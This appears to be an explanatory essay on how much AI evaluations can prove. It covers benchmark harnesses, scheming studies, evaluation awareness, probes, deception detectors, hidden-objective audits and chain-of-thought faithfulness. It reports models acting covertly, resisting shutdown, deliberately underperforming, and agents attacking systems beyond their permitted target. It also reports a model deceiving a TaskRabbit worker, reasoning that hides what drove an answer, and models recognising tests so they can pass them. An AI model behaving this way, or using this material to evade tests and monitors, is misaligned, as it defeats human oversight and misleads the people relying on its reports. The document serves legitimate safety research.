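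The effect was even larger on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two results published on the same day in September 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with a standard harness, which lets it carry forward the notes it chooses to write, and 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's features for preserving its reasoning and summarising long conversations. With reasoning effort set to "none", it still scored 96.7% using OpenAI's features, far above its best result without them.

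OpenAI had already seen a similar effect with the earlier model. On the benchmark's public games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% with the official harness and 38.3% with two settings changed. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. The model had to work out each game again at every turn, using only its past moves and brief notes.

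Because GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning was being discarded, its low score is weak evidence that it couldn't learn such games. Even a model that could learn would do badly if it kept losing its plans. The model solved some of the games in the later run, which shows that it could learn those.

Astra's score of 99.9% doesn't show that its 62.7% on the standard harness was a mistake. ARC Prize explains that the standard harness is for comparing models from different companies under the same minimal conditions, while the other shows how well a model does with the features its developer built for it. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* recounts that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. This mismatch undercuts the claim that the new model improved by 92 points. On the standard harness, Astra scored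 62.7% to Sol's 7.8%, which is still a large improvement.

### Why success is better evidence than failure

In one of the ARC-AGI-3 games, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got beyond the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol then completed all six levels with OpenAI's harness. That one success under suitable conditions was enough to show that a model could complete the game, which the earlier failures had not ruled out.

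Passing a hard task can be stronger evidence that a model has an ability than failing is that it lacks it. Suppose a model with the ability passes 60% of the time, even without deliberate concealment, because instructions can be unclear, tools can break and some attempts go wrong by chance. A model without the ability has few ways to succeed and passes only 2% of the time. A pass is then 30 times as likely if the model has the ability (a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.02), but a failure is only about 2.5 times as likely if it lacks it (0.98/0.4).

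Repeated failures, like repeated searches, add evidence only if they have separate causes. If the capable model's failures are independent of each other, three in a row favour inability by about 15 to 1. But if its 40% chance of failing comes entirely from the chance that an unsuitable harness makes every attempt fail, three failures favour inability by only about 2.4 to 1, the same as one failure.

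The claim that a system can't do something is also broader than the claim that it can. One clear success shows that the system can do the task under those conditions, but inability means failing with every harness, prompt and tool that anyone might try. Testers can still build a good case for inability by showing that the set-up works. If the same model in the same harness solves easier versions of a task and fails more often as they get harder, a broken tool or a misunderstood instruction is a much less likely explanation for the failures.

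A pass is no longer stronger evidence than a failure when an incapable system can get the right answer some other way. If leaked answers let an incapable system pass half the time, a pass by the model in the example favours ability by a factor of only 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and a failure favours inability by a factor of 0.5/0.4 = 1.25. Before relying on a pass, a tester has to find out whether the system got the answer without using the ability being tested.

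### Altering the data

Zhang and Li propose a direct way to check whether AI agents, systems that plan and carry out a task in many steps, answer biology questions by analysing the data file they are given, as they are supposed to. In one run, they asked which gene identifies a type of cell in blood vessels, after deleting that gene from the data. The agent observed that the gene, PECAM1, was missing but still gave it as the answer because it was the only option left. The benchmark marked this answer as fully correct.

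A single run can't show whether an answer depended on the data. Zhang and Li prove that for any run there could be two agents that behave identically on the original file and differently on an altered one. Someone who sees only the original run, even with all of the agent's working, can't tell these agents apart, so finding out whether the answer depended on the data requires changing the data.

For each question, they therefore made several versions of the file. In one they shuffled and renamed items without affecting the evidence for the answer. In another they removed that evidence, and in a third they changed it to support a different answer. Before running the agents, they specified a statistic that should determine the answer, and they used it to confirm that each change had the intended effect. They also removed signs of the editing, because an agent in an early trial had detected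 a swap from a file name left in the data.

They then calculated *evidence-grounded accuracy*. A correct answer counts only if the same agent also changes its answer or reports a lack of support when the evidence is gone, and follows the evidence when it is reversed. On 18 questions about data from single cells, with three runs for each model on each version, the results were:

| Model | Accuracy with data | Accuracy without data | Evidence-grounded accuracy |
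|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 81% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 94% | 80% | 35% |

The harmless changes hardly affected the answers, so chance variation doesn't explain the drop. When the evidence was missing, Anthropic's Claude models said so in only 35% of runs, and in 84% of those they still gave the original answer. When the evidence pointed the other way, they followed it in 61% of runs.

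Sticking to the original answer can be justified. A biologist whose data contradicted an established fact might reasonably suspect the data file, since a strong prior can outweigh one dataset. Zhang and Li reply that most runs that kept the original answer never mentioned a conflict. The agents also followed the data only slightly more often when the reversal looked biologically ordinary, in 67% of runs.

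Zhang and Li also tested the role of prior knowledge by replacing every gene's name with a meaningless code in ten questions about genes. Accuracy without the data fell from 87% to 27%, which is near chance, while accuracy with the data barely changed. With the names hidden, the agents followed reversed evidence in 93% of runs, up from 58%. Agents that can do this can analyse the data, so the low scores in the table don't show that they lack the ability. The scores do weaken the inference that a correct answer on this benchmark came from analysing the data. Hiding the names also removed other hints, so prior knowledge may not be the whole explanation.

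With 18 questions, the order of the models is uncertain. Haiku's lead comes partly from changing its answer without reporting that anything was missing. Under a stricter rule that requires such a report, all the agents score between 17% and 28%. The method also needs questions for which someone can say exactly what the data support. Only 22 of the benchmark's 193 questions qualified, and Zhang and Li dropped four of those because the original data didn't support the official answer.

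### From ability to disposition

An agent that analyses data correctly in a test may not do so at work, and test results support claims about an agent's aims even less well. Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute compare research on *scheming* ("covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals") to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

Allen and Beatrix Gardner raised a chimpanzee called Washoe, who learned 132 signs and reportedly signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. She may have invented a phrase, as enthusiasts believed, or she may have signed "water" and "bird" separately. Nobody had counted how often such combinations would occur by chance. Herbert Terrace, who had hoped to show that his chimpanzee Nim could use language, recorded every session and found that the trainers were unknowingly prompting the signs. Nim's longest "sentence"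 was sixteen signs begging for an orange. It had no grammar, and an animal that kept signing until food arrived would have produced the same signs.

Summerfield and colleagues find similar weaknesses in studies of scheming. In a famous story, GPT-4 hires a worker through the website TaskRabbit and pretends to be blind so that he will solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher suggested the website and did the browsing. In another study, researchers told models to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and the models did. This shows that the models can underperform, but a model that was only following instructions would do the same.

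Summerfield and colleagues also object to scenarios that give a model two conflicting instructions. If a model is told both to finish some problems and to shut down, and it sometimes blocks the shutdown, people may infer that it wants to survive. They suggest also giving the model equally contradictory instructions about which dessert to recommend. If it wavered just as often, its resistance to shutdown would be no evidence of a wish to survive.

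A test can give much stronger evidence that a model has a general tendency to deceive if it doesn't order the model to reach its goal at all costs, even though the model will then deceive less often. Suppose that under this order, a model with the tendency deceives its user in 90% of runs, and a model that only follows orders does so in 80%. A deceptive run is then only about 1.1 times as likely if the model has the tendency. Without the order, the rates might be 20% and 1%, which would make a deceptive run 20 times as likely if the model has the tendency.

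Researchers who defend these studies accept much of the criticism but argue that the need for controls depends on the purpose of the test. Controls are essential for estimating how often a model would misbehave in practice. They matter less for testing whether a model could carry out a sophisticated deception at all, or for finding exceptions to a claim that it *never* breaks its developer's rules, because one clear case may be enough. This reply is sound, but one case doesn't show how often the behaviour happens, and readers tend to assume it does.

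The defenders are less willing to give up words such as "belief" and "intention". Summerfield and colleagues compare a model to an actor, whose willingness to betray friends on stage reveals little about what he would do at home. The defenders answer that if a model plays characters with beliefs and aims, those words describe the characters accurately, and the helpful assistant that users normally meet is one of those characters. They add that deceiving someone involves trying to make him believe something the deceiver doesn't, so nobody can study deception without attributing beliefs. This justifies using the vocabulary, but not inferring the assistant's dispositions from a part that a researcher wrote for the model. *Position* (2026), which also calls for stronger evidence about misalignment, notes that even similar set-ups for detecting deception lead to inconsistent conclusions, partly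 because it is unclear what a model believes.

*Scheming in the wild* (2026) accepts that experiments often lack hypotheses, demonstrate capability rather than propensity, and differ too much from ordinary use. It instead searches public sources for incidents outside the laboratory. This avoids the problem of contrived scenarios. However, people publish striking exchanges and ignore uneventful ones, so a collection of incidents can show that a behaviour occurs in use but not how common it is.

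A developer can measure how often a model does something by running the same situation many times. After its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face's systems during a test in July 2026, OpenAI built an evaluation of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the target it has permission to attack. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. This is good evidence that the two models behave differently in that evaluation. How low Astra's true rate must be depends on the number of runs. If the rate were 2%, a hundred independent runs would contain no violation about 13% of the time, so a hundred runs without a violation could not rule it out. A system used by millions of people will also meet situations that the test did not include.

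## AI systems that can tell they are being tested

Drivers slow down when they see a speed camera, so its readings are poor evidence of how fast they drive elsewhere. Fossils and bloodstains don't react to investigators this way, but a language model may. The text of a test question may contain signs that it comes from a test, and a model that recognizes them may behave differently from how it would in ordinary use.

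A model shows *evaluation awareness* if its behaviour depends on signs that it is being tested. It may simply have learned to answer a certain style of question in a certain way, without consciousness or a plan. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) point out in *EvalDetectBench* that a model may behave worse in a test, rather than better, because it detects that its actions in a simulation have no real consequences. If testers learn that a model's behaviour depended on recognising the test, they have an undercutting defeater, which is a reason to doubt that the results show how the model behaves in ordinary use.

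### Why more passes may not help

Suppose that an acceptable model passes each test with probability 0.99 and an unacceptable one with probability 0.3. But one unacceptable model in ten recognises every test and passes as often as an acceptable one. The probability that an unacceptable model passes a test is then

0.1 × 0.99 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.369

One pass therefore favours the hypothesis that the model is acceptable by a factor of 0.99/0.369, or about 2.7. If the results of separate tests are independent for each of the three kinds of model, the likelihood ratio after n passes in a row is

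1 / [0.1 + 0.9 × (0.3/0.99)^n]

| Passes in a row | Ratio if no unacceptable model recognises tests | Ratio if one in ten recognises every test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 10.9 | 5.5 |
| 3 | 36 | 8.0 |
| 5 | 391 | 9.8 |
| 10 | about 153,000 | just under 10 |

After five passes, about 98% of the remaining unacceptable models are ones that recognise tests. Further tests hardly help, because these models pass as often as acceptable ones. The likelihood ratio can never exceed 10, which is one divided by the share of unacceptable models that recognise every test (10%). Someone who starts with even odds can therefore never be more than 91% confident that the model is acceptable, however many tests it passes. False positives limit the strength of a DNA match in the same way.

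A failure is still strong evidence that a model is unacceptable. An acceptable model fails 1% of the time and an unacceptable one 63.1% of the time, so a single failure multiplies the odds that the model is unacceptable by about 63.

The ceiling exists only because some models recognise *every* test. Suppose instead that all unacceptable models recognise each test with probability 0.8, independently of the others. They would pass 85.2% of the time, so each pass would favour an acceptable model by a factor of only 1.16. These factors multiply, so 31 passes in a row would give a combined factor above 100. Varying the tests therefore helps, because a model that recognises one may fail to recognise the next. The ceiling returns if all the tests share a telltale feature, because a model that has learned that feature will recognise them all.

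### Two models with the same test results

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, treats this as a problem of identifiability. He describes a model by its *policy*, which gives the probability of each action, given the interaction so far and any signal about whether a test is under way. His theorem has three assumptions:

- The tester observes behaviour in only a finite set of situations.
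- The possible models include some whose actions depend on signals about whether a test is under way.
- Two different models act identically in every tested situation but differently elsewhere.

Therefore, no test confined to those situations can show which of the two models the tester has. The probability of any test record depends on the tester's inputs and the model's probability of each action. Both are the same for the two models, so every possible record is equally probable under each, and the likelihood ratio is always 1.

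The proof depends mainly on the third assumption. If two models act alike in every test, the tests can't tell them apart. The conclusion would also hold for a model that never notices tests but fails in some situation that nobody tried. Santos-Grueiro accepts this and applies his result both to models that are only fragile and to models that pursue different aims in different contexts.

He illustrates the theorem with two simulated agents that have to reach a goal without stepping in lava. All the test layouts have blue guardrails, but in deployment the guardrails are there only half the time. One agent always avoids the lava. The other avoids it when there are plenty of guardrails and otherwise takes a risky short cut. In 100,000 test runs, the cautious agent failed 9 times and the other 8 times. In 100,000 deployment runs, the cautious agent failed 24 times and the other more than 48,000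 times. A few test runs without guardrails would have revealed the difference, but another million with them would not have.

Santos-Grueiro also built a small language model that switched perfectly between two harmless responses, depending on whether its instructions announced a test. When he reworded the announcements, the model gave the intended response only 16% of the time. The model shows that such switching is possible, but not that ordinary training produces it. The drop to 16% suggests that rewording a test can expose a switch that depends on a particular phrase.

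He writes that behavioural testing is still indispensable for measuring what systems can do and for filtering out clearly incompetent ones. His theorem does not imply that good behaviour in a test is deceptive. Benchmarks can validly measure performance under their own conditions, but he considers it a mistake to extend their results to a model's behaviour everywhere.

The theorem leaves open how different the two models could be, and a separate result limits this. A model can respond to the difference between test and use only through what it observes. By the data processing inequality, its actions therefore can't contain more information about that difference than its observations do. If I is the mutual information between what the model observes and whether it is in a test, with test and use equally likely, then

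V ≤ √(2 × I)

V is the largest difference between test and use in the probability of any action or set of actions. If observations carry 0.02 bits about whether a test is under way, the probability of any action can be at most 0.2 higher in use than in the test. This is only mildly reassuring, because a harmful act that never happened in tests could still happen in a fifth of real cases. At half a bit or more, the limit is at least 1 and rules out nothing.

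### A grader that reads only final answers

Santos-Grueiro focuses on what a model tends to do. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, argues that testers' own limits determine what they can learn about the distinctions a model is able to draw.

He represents every system, including the evaluator, by a *partition* of all possible inputs, which groups together those the system can't tell apart. He assumes that a system's reply depends on an input only through what the system perceives, so it must give the same reply to every input in a group.

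In his example, an evaluator sends out worked solutions to problems. The reasoning in each is either valid or flawed, and the final answer is a digit from 0 to 9, so there are twenty possible solutions. The evaluator reads only the final answer. To pass, a system must return a solution that the evaluator can't distinguish from the one it sent. Mahran compares several systems:

| What the system perceives | Result |
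|---|---|
| Both the reasoning and the answer | Can pass on all twenty |
| Only the answer | Can pass on all twenty |
| Only the answer, and it mistakes 8 for 3 | Must fail on a 3 or an 8 |

A system that perceives the reasoning can reply exactly as if it perceived only the answer, so the evaluator can't distinguish it from a system that does perceive only the answer. But a system that mistakes 8 for 3 has to give the same reply to both, and that reply can't be right for both. Because a system can't act on distinctions it misses, passing on every possible input shows that it draws at least the distinctions the evaluator can grade. A pass can't rule out that the system draws other distinctions, because it could be ignoring them.

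Suppose a second evaluator checks only the reasoning. A system that perceives the reasoning can now prove that it does. If it hides this ability by always returning "valid reasoning", it will fail on all ten flawed solutions, as will a system that can't perceive the reasoning. The extra evaluator makes success more informative, but failure could still come from either concealment or inability.

Failure is therefore a poor test for concealment. With the original evaluator, anyone who treated failures as a sign of concealment would suspect the system that mistakes 8 for 3 and clear the one that hides what it perceives. Mahran recommends checking any method of detecting concealment on systems that are weak but conceal nothing, to find out how often it flags them.

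His result also weakens the last section's best evidence for inability, which is that a model solves easy versions of a task and fails more often as they get harder. A model that can solve the hard versions could produce the same pattern by imitating a weaker model. Mahran concludes that anyone who infers from behaviour alone that a model lacks an ability must assume that the model is cooperating.

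### From the proofs to real models

Santos-Grueiro's first two assumptions are realistic, since every test covers a finite number of situations and language models adapt their replies to all sorts of cues. But his theorem requires only that a model with identical test results and different behaviour elsewhere could exist. Such a model nearly always could, just as a burglar could leave exactly the traces that an innocent visitor would. How worrying this is depends on how probable such a model is. In the worked example, the ceiling was 10 because one in ten unacceptable models recognised every test. If only one in a million did, the ceiling would be a million, and passing many tests would be excellent evidence. The theorem doesn't help estimate what share of unacceptable models recognise every test.

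Mahran's theory departs further from real models. He assumes that a system either tells two inputs apart or doesn't, while real models often distinguish inputs unreliably. He also assumes that the same input always gets the same reply, though many models choose their words partly at random. He calculates that with such randomness, a system that confuses two inputs could pass on both by luck with a probability of at most 1/4, or at most 1/4^m with m attempts at each input. Testers also can't try every possible input, and they won't discover a confusion if they don't test the pair involved.

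A more serious limitation is that Mahran counts copying as a way of telling inputs apart. A language model that can repeat its prompt word for word therefore distinguishes every prompt from every other, even if it understands none of them. Most of such a model's wrong answers come from a lack of competence, which the theory does little to explain, rather than from a missing distinction. Mahran accepts this and claims only that a model must draw a distinction to do any task that depends on it.

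His claim that a system can always imitate a less perceptive one is also about what is possible. The system would have to be willing to do so, know how its evaluator perceives things, and be able to work out the right replies. For present models, both theories are most useful as a check on testers' claims, because they identify conclusions that test results can't support on their own. Whether a particular model is concealing anything is an empirical question.

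### How often models recognise tests

Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), a study carried out with OpenAI, examines a method for reducing scheming by teaching a model to read and reason about rules against it before acting. OpenAI reports that the rate of covert actions in tests fell from 13% to 0.4% for its model o3, and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. Both organisations warn that the models' growing ability to recognise tests complicates these results. The rates could have fallen because the models stopped scheming or because they became better at recognising tests.

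After the training, o3 mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test in 4.5% of runs, up from 2.3%, and o4-mini did so in 5.5%, up from 0.9%. Even if every additional run with such a mention would otherwise have included a covert action, this increase would explain only 2.2 of the 12.6 percentage points by which o3's rate of covert actions fell. For o4-mini, it could explain 4.6 of 8.4 points. Recognising tests may explain more of the fall if the models often did so without mentioning it.

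The researchers edited the models' reasoning to test whether such remarks affect behaviour. Adding or removing sentences such as "This might be an alignment test" changed how often the models acted covertly. This is better evidence than a correlation in unedited runs, where a third factor could have caused both the remarks and the good behaviour.

Awareness of being tested also increased without any training against scheming. In an experimental OpenAI training run that aimed only to improve capabilities, the rate of awareness rose from 2% to 20.6%. Li and colleagues cite a larger rise, from 20% to 80%, during the training of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. These figures come from different tests, so they aren't directly comparable. They also count only the awareness that models express in writing. Li and colleagues report that models without a written reasoning stage mention tests less than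 1% of the time, but these models may still recognise tests without mentioning them.

Li and colleagues asked 12 models directly whether records of conversations and longer tasks came from tests or real use. Of the 746 records, 413 came from tests and 333 from real use. Each model answered up to five questions per record, such as whether the interaction probably came from a benchmark or from real use. Its score for the record was the share of its answers that indicated a test.

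They then calculated each model's AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test gets a higher score than a randomly chosen record of real use, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect recognition gives 1. The results ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. For each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model tested scored higher than the company's older ones.

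Using the same five questions for every model, instead of choosing the best ones for each, lowered the AUROC by up to 0.08. The wording of the questions also mattered. On two of the benchmarks, GPT-5.4 almost never answered that the motive was to measure performance, but when asked where the same records came from, it usually answered that they came from a test. Whether a model seems aware of a test may therefore depend on how researchers word the question.

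Scores were also biased by which model had written a conversation. Every model judged real conversations written by Claude models to be more like real use than those written by GPT or Gemini models. In this comparison, which model wrote a conversation accounted for about 11% of the variation in scores. Comparing tests written by one model with conversations written by another may therefore measure how well a judge recognises a writing style. Replacing up to nine of the last messages with new ones from the judge did not remove this bias.

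An AUROC of 0.89 is well short of the perfect recognition in the worked example. A model with roughly that score might correctly label 80% of tests but also mislabel 20% of real conversations as tests. If it misbehaved whenever it did not label a conversation as a test, it would misbehave in a fifth of the tests. It would have only about a 1% chance of getting through twenty tests undetected, assuming its mistakes were independent. It could lower its risk of detection by also behaving well when it was unsure, but it would then behave well in more of its real work too.

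This is less reassuring for any single test, because some are much easier to recognise than others. On some of the benchmarks, more than 83% of the answers from three leading models pointed to a test. Real use is also hard to represent, and the public records Li and colleagues used probably differ from any company's actual traffic.

The study measured whether models can recognise a test when asked, not whether they do so unprompted or act on it. It treats the results as an upper limit, since a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so spontaneously. But this assumes that the model answers honestly, and a model might hide its awareness.

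### Reading a model's activations

Researchers can also look for evidence in a language model's *activations*, the long lists of numbers it calculates internally as it processes text. If two models act identically in a test but use different internal processes, their activations may differ. Santos-Grueiro therefore recommends using activations as evidence, though he doesn't claim that current methods for reading them can guarantee anything.

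A *probe* is a simple classifier that predicts some property from these numbers. To build one for evaluation awareness, a researcher collects texts from tests and from real use, labels each one, runs them through the model and records the activations at a chosen point. A common kind of probe then calculates

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

Here x is the list of activations, w is a list of weights, and b is a constant. The term w·x is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight. Training adjusts w and b until p is close to 1 for texts from tests and close to 0 for the others. The researcher then checks the probe on texts that were not used in training. According to Li and colleagues, Nguyen and others used simple probes in 2025 to distinguish tests from real use based on the activations of Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct.

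A probe can be accurate for the wrong reasons. If most of the tests in the training data are about mathematics, it may learn to detect mathematics instead of tests. Researchers can check for this by using tests and real conversations on the same topics. A probe may also learn the labels itself instead of reading something the model represents, which researchers can check with a *control task*. For a probe that labels individual words, the researcher gives each word in the vocabulary a random label, then trains the same kind of probe to predict these labels in new sentences. Because the labels are random, a probe that predicts them well must have memorised which word has which label. If it does nearly as well on the random labels as on the real ones, its accuracy on the real ones is weak evidence about what the model represents.

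Even a good probe shows only that a model's activations contain some information, not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers strengthen or weaken the pattern that the probe detects while the model is running, and see whether its behaviour changes. Li and colleagues cite several studies, including work by Anthropic, in which changing patterns linked to evaluation awareness altered behaviour relevant to safety. Since any large disturbance might change a model's behaviour, researchers should also try random changes of the same size.

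Such an intervention could raise the ceiling on how strongly passed tests can support the claim that a model is acceptable. Suppose that, in the worked example, it stops nine out of ten test-recognising models from recognising any test and has no other effect. Only 1% of unacceptable models would still pass as often as acceptable ones, and the ceiling would rise from 10 to 100. Testers would need separate evidence of how often the intervention works before relying on that figure.

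Mahran describes a cruder intervention by Tice and colleagues, who added random noise to models' weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Models working at their true ability got worse as the noise increased, but models that were deliberately underperforming sometimes improved, probably because the noise disrupted the underperformance before it destroyed the ability. When the underperformance came from an instruction, the improvement was statistically significant in all 17 combinations of model and benchmark. This is consistent with Mahran's theorem, which concerns tests of an unchanged system. Tice and colleagues caution that the effect may be weaker on harder tasks, where the ability may be more fragile.

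Mahran also shows that probes share a limitation with behavioural tests. If a probe gives different readings for two inputs, the model's activations must differ between them, but they may also differ when the readings are the same, in a way that the probe doesn't pick up. A probe's failure to find signs of evaluation awareness is therefore weak evidence that there is none.

### Deception without known examples

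Researchers can label texts as tests or real use because they know where the texts came from, but they have no comparable way to label deception. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that this is the main obstacle to building a reliable detector. They focus on *strategic deception*, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief in order to bring about some outcome. Without clear cases of both deception and honesty, researchers can't measure how often a detector goes off in each, so they can't calculate a likelihood ratio for its alarm.

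Behaviour that misleads people may not be strategic. Smith and colleagues give the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to fool its owner, or it may have learned that whining gets the door opened. If it whines in the same way when the owner is clearly sceptical, that suggests a habit. Researchers can run similar experiments on models by changing what the other party seems to believe, but most collections of supposed examples of deception don't include such checks.

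Role-play also makes it harder to train a probe to detect deception. In one scenario from the MASK dataset, a Secret Service agent guarding classified documents has a reason to lie to the President about a security breach. When Smith and colleagues gave this scenario to Gemini 2.5 Pro, it wrote the agent's lie and described his posture and steady voice, as a novelist might. When they asked the model what job the person writing such prompts probably had, it answered "AI researcher" for many MASK prompts but rarely for prompts from real applications. A probe trained on these examples may learn to detect fiction or evaluation awareness instead of deception.

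A prompt may also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and then had great difficulty getting it to give up this claim. By contrast, with the MASK prompts, telling the model that it could stop role-playing nearly always got it to give up its claim. They conclude that Gemini may have come to believe that it was Qwen. If so, a researcher who labelled its statements as lies would be training a probe on honest mistakes.

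In another case, the researchers asked a smaller model, Gemma 3, a hazardous multiple-choice question and told it to reply with a single letter. It often gave a wrong answer and then explained that it was trying to hinder the user. A dataset that recorded only the letter would count this as deception, although a model trying to deceive the user would be unlikely to add that explanation.

A detector trained on simple cases might still work on strategic deception, but Smith and colleagues point out that nobody can check this without clear examples of such deception. The detector would also work only if different kinds of deception left a similar internal sign, and they expect simple, habitual kinds to have separate mechanisms. For now, an alarm from such a detector is a good reason to investigate, but nobody can say how much it should change the odds that the model is deceiving someone.

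### Searching for a planted objective

Researchers can create cases with a known answer by giving a model a hidden objective and asking people who don't know what it is to find it. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Four teams investigated the same model, and three found its objective. Those three had access to the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send it messages and read its replies.

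The one unsuccessful team's failure is what we would expect if behaviour alone often fails to reveal an objective, but a single failure is little evidence. The study also doesn't show that reading activations made the difference, because the successful teams could search the training data as well. Their methods included analysing the model's internal workings, testing its behaviour and searching the data.

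A planted objective is a more reliable check on investigators' findings than a researcher's guess about what a model is thinking, but it is still imperfect. Smith and colleagues warn that training may change what a model does without giving it the intended belief or aim. They cite Slocum and others, whose attempts to give models false beliefs sometimes failed, especially when the beliefs were implausible. If investigators don't find a planted belief, they may have missed it, or the training may not have instilled it.

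Audits of this kind could eventually show how much weight to give an audit that finds nothing. If investigators found three out of four hidden objectives and never reported one that wasn't there, finding nothing would have a likelihood ratio of 0.25. Four teams studying one model can't establish a detection rate. Even a rate based on hundreds of planted objectives might be too optimistic for ordinary models, because an objective that nobody planted may be harder to find in the training data.

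## What AI systems write about themselves

Investigators looking for a hidden objective can also ask the model what its objective is. Language models answer questions about their aims, their reasoning and even their feelings, and many write out pages of reasoning before they answer. A reader can treat all of this as testimony, but testimony is worthless if the witness would have said the same thing whatever had happened. A model's statement about itself is therefore evidence only if the state it describes helps to cause the statement and the model would be less likely to produce the statement without that state.

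A true statement can fail both conditions. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, gives the example of a model describing itself as a transformer, the design behind nearly all language models. The description is correct, but the model may write it only because it was trained to. A model with a different design would write the same thing after the same training. If the developers who chose the design also chose the training text, the sentence is evidence in the way a label on a jar is, and its value depends entirely on whether the developers labelled the model correctly.

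Some statements that AI models write about themselves are easy to check. If a model writes that it is 80% sure of each of a hundred answers, a researcher can count how many are right. It is much harder to check what a model writes about why it gave an answer, or about what giving the answer was like.

### Planting a hint

The reasoning that a model writes before its answer is called its *chain of thought*. It is *faithful* to the degree that it reports what in fact produced the answer. Researchers can't simply look up what produced an answer, so they plant a cause that they know about:

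1. The model answers a multiple-choice question without help.
2. It gets the same question again with a hint that points to one of the options. The hint may say that a Stanford professor favours that option, for example, or include what looks like an answer key.
3. If the model switches to that option, the researchers infer that the hint caused the switch.
4. They check whether the model's reasoning acknowledges the hint.

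The faithfulness rate is how often a model's reasoning acknowledges a hint that made it switch its answer. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic measured this rate in 2025 with six kinds of hint. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Reasoning that left the hint out tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it. When training led models to exploit hints more often, they acknowledged doing so less than 2% of the time.

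When a chain of thought acknowledges only 25% of the hints a model uses, a missing acknowledgement is weak evidence that the model didn't use a hint. If a reader thinks it as likely as not that a model used a hint, and models never acknowledge hints they didn't use, finding no acknowledgement lowers the probability only from 50% to 43%.

Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download and found faithfulness rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice its score in Anthropic's study. In a similar test, Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, got 59% for the same model and 7% for a DeepSeek model not trained to reason. Young suggests three reasons for the difference from Anthropic's result: his hints were more explicit, DeepSeek-R1 may have changed between the studies, and his test counted more kinds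 of remark as acknowledging the hint. A faithfulness rate therefore depends on the test as well as the model.

The share of reasoning chains rated faithful also depends on the grading method. For hints about a professor's opinion, a method that began with a keyword search rated 97.3% of the chains as faithful, while Claude Sonnet 4 rated only 53.9% of the same chains that way. The keyword search accepted any mention of the professor, whereas Claude had to judge whether the reasoning depended on the professor's view.

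Someone who sees only the final answer learns much less. Using a keyword search, Young found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but in only 28.6% of the answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93% of its chains of thought and in none of its answers. Young describes this as suppression, but answers are also much shorter than the reasoning behind them, and a model may omit the hint for the same reason it omits most of its other steps.

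*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that leaving out a hint doesn't make reasoning unfaithful, because no step-by-step account could contain everything a model computes. This is a fair defence, since an omission isn't necessarily a lie, but it doesn't help a reader who wants to know what influenced the answer. The problem also arises without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models that give the same answer to two contradictory questions and support it with different reasoning each time. At least one of those arguments probably had little to do with how the model reached its answer.

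### Reasoning that a model needs

METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) treats a language model's chain of thought as a scratchpad, which should be most informative when the model can't do the task without it. Similarly, someone who multiplies 4,867 by 3,925 on paper needs to write down the intermediate steps, so her writing shows how she got the answer. She can multiply 2 by 3 in her head, so anything she writes beside that answer need not show how she got it.

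Researchers can test whether a model needs its reasoning by interfering with it. Young describes experiments in which Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short or inserted mistakes, then checked whether the answer changed. If the answer stayed the same, the model didn't need that text. They found that how much models relied on their reasoning varied a great deal from task to task.

METR tested whether models needed written reasoning to understand a clue by asking them to work out what it meant without writing any reasoning first. Every model it tested could easily do this with the three kinds of clue METR had copied from Anthropic, so the models didn't need to write about them. METR then built harder clues, some of which gave the answer only as a calculation, such as the length of a Latin phrase plus some number. When METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 198 multiple-choice questions twice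 without any clues, the model got 52 wrong the first time and 16 of those right the second time. Some of the changed answers that researchers attributed to clues in the original test may therefore have been lucky guesses. To fix this, METR replaced the multiple-choice questions with mathematics problems that had whole-number answers, and used only those that the model had failed ten times in a row.

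METR examined 21,272 runs in which the model needed written reasoning to understand the clue. It found only three in which the model plausibly neither showed its steps nor mentioned the clue, and those three may have been mislabelled.

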